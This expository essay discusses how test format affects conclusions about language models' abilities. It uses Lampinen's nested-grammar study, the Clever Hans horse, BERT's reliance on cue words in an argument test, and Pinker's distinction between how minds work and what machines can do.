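A dispute about grammar shows how much the format of a test can matter. In the sentence "The lamps that the girl near the windows likes are old," the verb "likes" has to agree with "girl", although the plural "windows" comes right before it, and "are" has to agree with "lamps", eight words back. To test a language model, researchers give it the sentence up to one of the verbs and compare the probabilities it assigns to the singular and plural forms.

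Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that transformers were nearly perfect on the inner verb in short sentences of this type. When the researchers added three words, such as "near the windows", the models did worse than chance. People had done better in an earlier experiment, so it looked as though transformers couldn't handle one phrase nested inside another as people do.

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and practice before the test, while the models had received neither. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), he put a few completed example sentences in front of each question, much less help than the people had been given. A large model then made fewer errors than the people, with no change to its parameters. It also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced. When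 Lampinen reexamined the human results, he found that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they began.

The examples more likely showed the model what kind of text to continue than taught it a skill it didn't already have. A handful of sentences is very little from which to learn how nested grammar works, and a model that had only copied their pattern would probably have failed on the more deeply nested sentences.

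### Clever Hans

Changing a test until the subject passes can also mislead, because a subject can pass without having the ability. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans nearly always got them wrong. The horse had been watching the questioner, who unintentionally moved their head slightly when the taps reached the right number.

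Language models have taken shortcuts of this kind. Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test in which a model had to choose which of two statements made an argument work. BERT scored 77%, only three points below people with no training in the task. They found that it relied on words such as "not", which appeared more often in the right answers. They then added a mirror image of each question, with the conclusion reversed and the two answers swapped, so that such words no longer predicted the right answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, when guessing would get 50%.

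Lampinen and Pfungst each overturned an earlier conclusion by changing the test, Lampinen in the subject's favour and Pfungst against it. Both results are convincing because each researcher had a specific idea of what was distorting the original result and changed that. Trying a hundred prompts until one works gives much weaker evidence, especially if some of the prompts contain hints. Testing with new questions also helps, since a real ability should carry over to them and a shortcut often won't.

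### Working like a mind and matching one

Steven Pinker separates two questions that arguments about animals and machines tend to mix. The scientific question is whether the human mind works the way GPT-3 does, and the engineering question is whether people can build a better AI by making models like GPT-3 larger. An aeroplane can outdo a bird without flapping its wings, so the answers may differ.

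A fact can also matter a great deal for whether a machine learns as people do, but very little for what it can do. Pinker notes that GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, equal to some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. This is good evidence that children don't learn language as GPT-3 did, even if Buckner is right that people undercount what children see. But the difference needn't concern an engineer who already has half a trillion words to train a model on.

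How little practice animals need should worry an engineer who is building a robot. There is no internet-sized collection of recorded movements for the robot to learn from, and a robot that learns by trial and error breaks things. Engineers would badly like to copy whatever lets a foal run within minutes of birth and a teenager drive after a few hours of practice.
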